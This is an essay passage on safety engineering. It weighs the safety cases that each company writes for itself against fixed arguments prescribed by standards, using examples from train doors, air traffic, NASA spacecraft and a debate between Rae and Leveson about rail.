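Alan Wassyng, Tom Maibaum, Mark Lawford and Hans Bherer took a third position in a 2010 paper on whether there is a case against safety cases. They wanted explicit justification, but did not want each company to invent its own. Standards for each kind of product would specify the argument and the evidence it needs in advance. Habli and colleagues treat this as a credible alternative to current safety cases and note that it is modelled on the prescriptive standards and inspections used in civil engineering.

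For train doors, a committee of specialists could write the argument once, in a standard. The standard would list the hazards that every door must control, including a sliding train, and set the number of braking tests on wet rails and the pass mark. A manufacturer could not choose easier tests. Assessors would need to learn only one argument and could compare doors more easily. Each company would also avoid the cost of writing its own argument from scratch.

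The proposal therefore deals with all the conflicts over evidence, assessors and money, as long as the committee is right. If it is wrong, every manufacturer repeats the mistake. Experts from two continents backed the air traffic standard, yet it rested on an analysis that Leveson found appalling. There is also little evidence that standards work. According to Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, aviation software has a good safety record, but little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software are the reason.

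A fixed argument also suits some products better than others. Thousands of train doors do nearly the same job, so a committee writing an argument for them has plenty of experience to use. NASA builds spacecraft that may have no close predecessor. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2024) explain that the agency is developing a standard that will set objectives and call for both risk analysis and an assurance case. This approach makes sense where nobody could write the right argument beforehand.

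Railways may already be close to what Wassyng and his co-authors wanted. Rae saw no reason safety cases, done properly, should not be better than prescription, since somebody must always decide whether a rule suits the system, and prescription provides nowhere to record that decision. But Rae doubted that any industry consistently did them properly, and compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but everyone drives at 50. Rae's one possible exception was rail, where history and regulation largely determine which arguments and evidence go into the case. Leveson answered that she had heard of many serious rail accidents in the past year. She gave no accident rates, and the news is a poor guide to them because it reports deadly derailments from around the world but not years of safe running.
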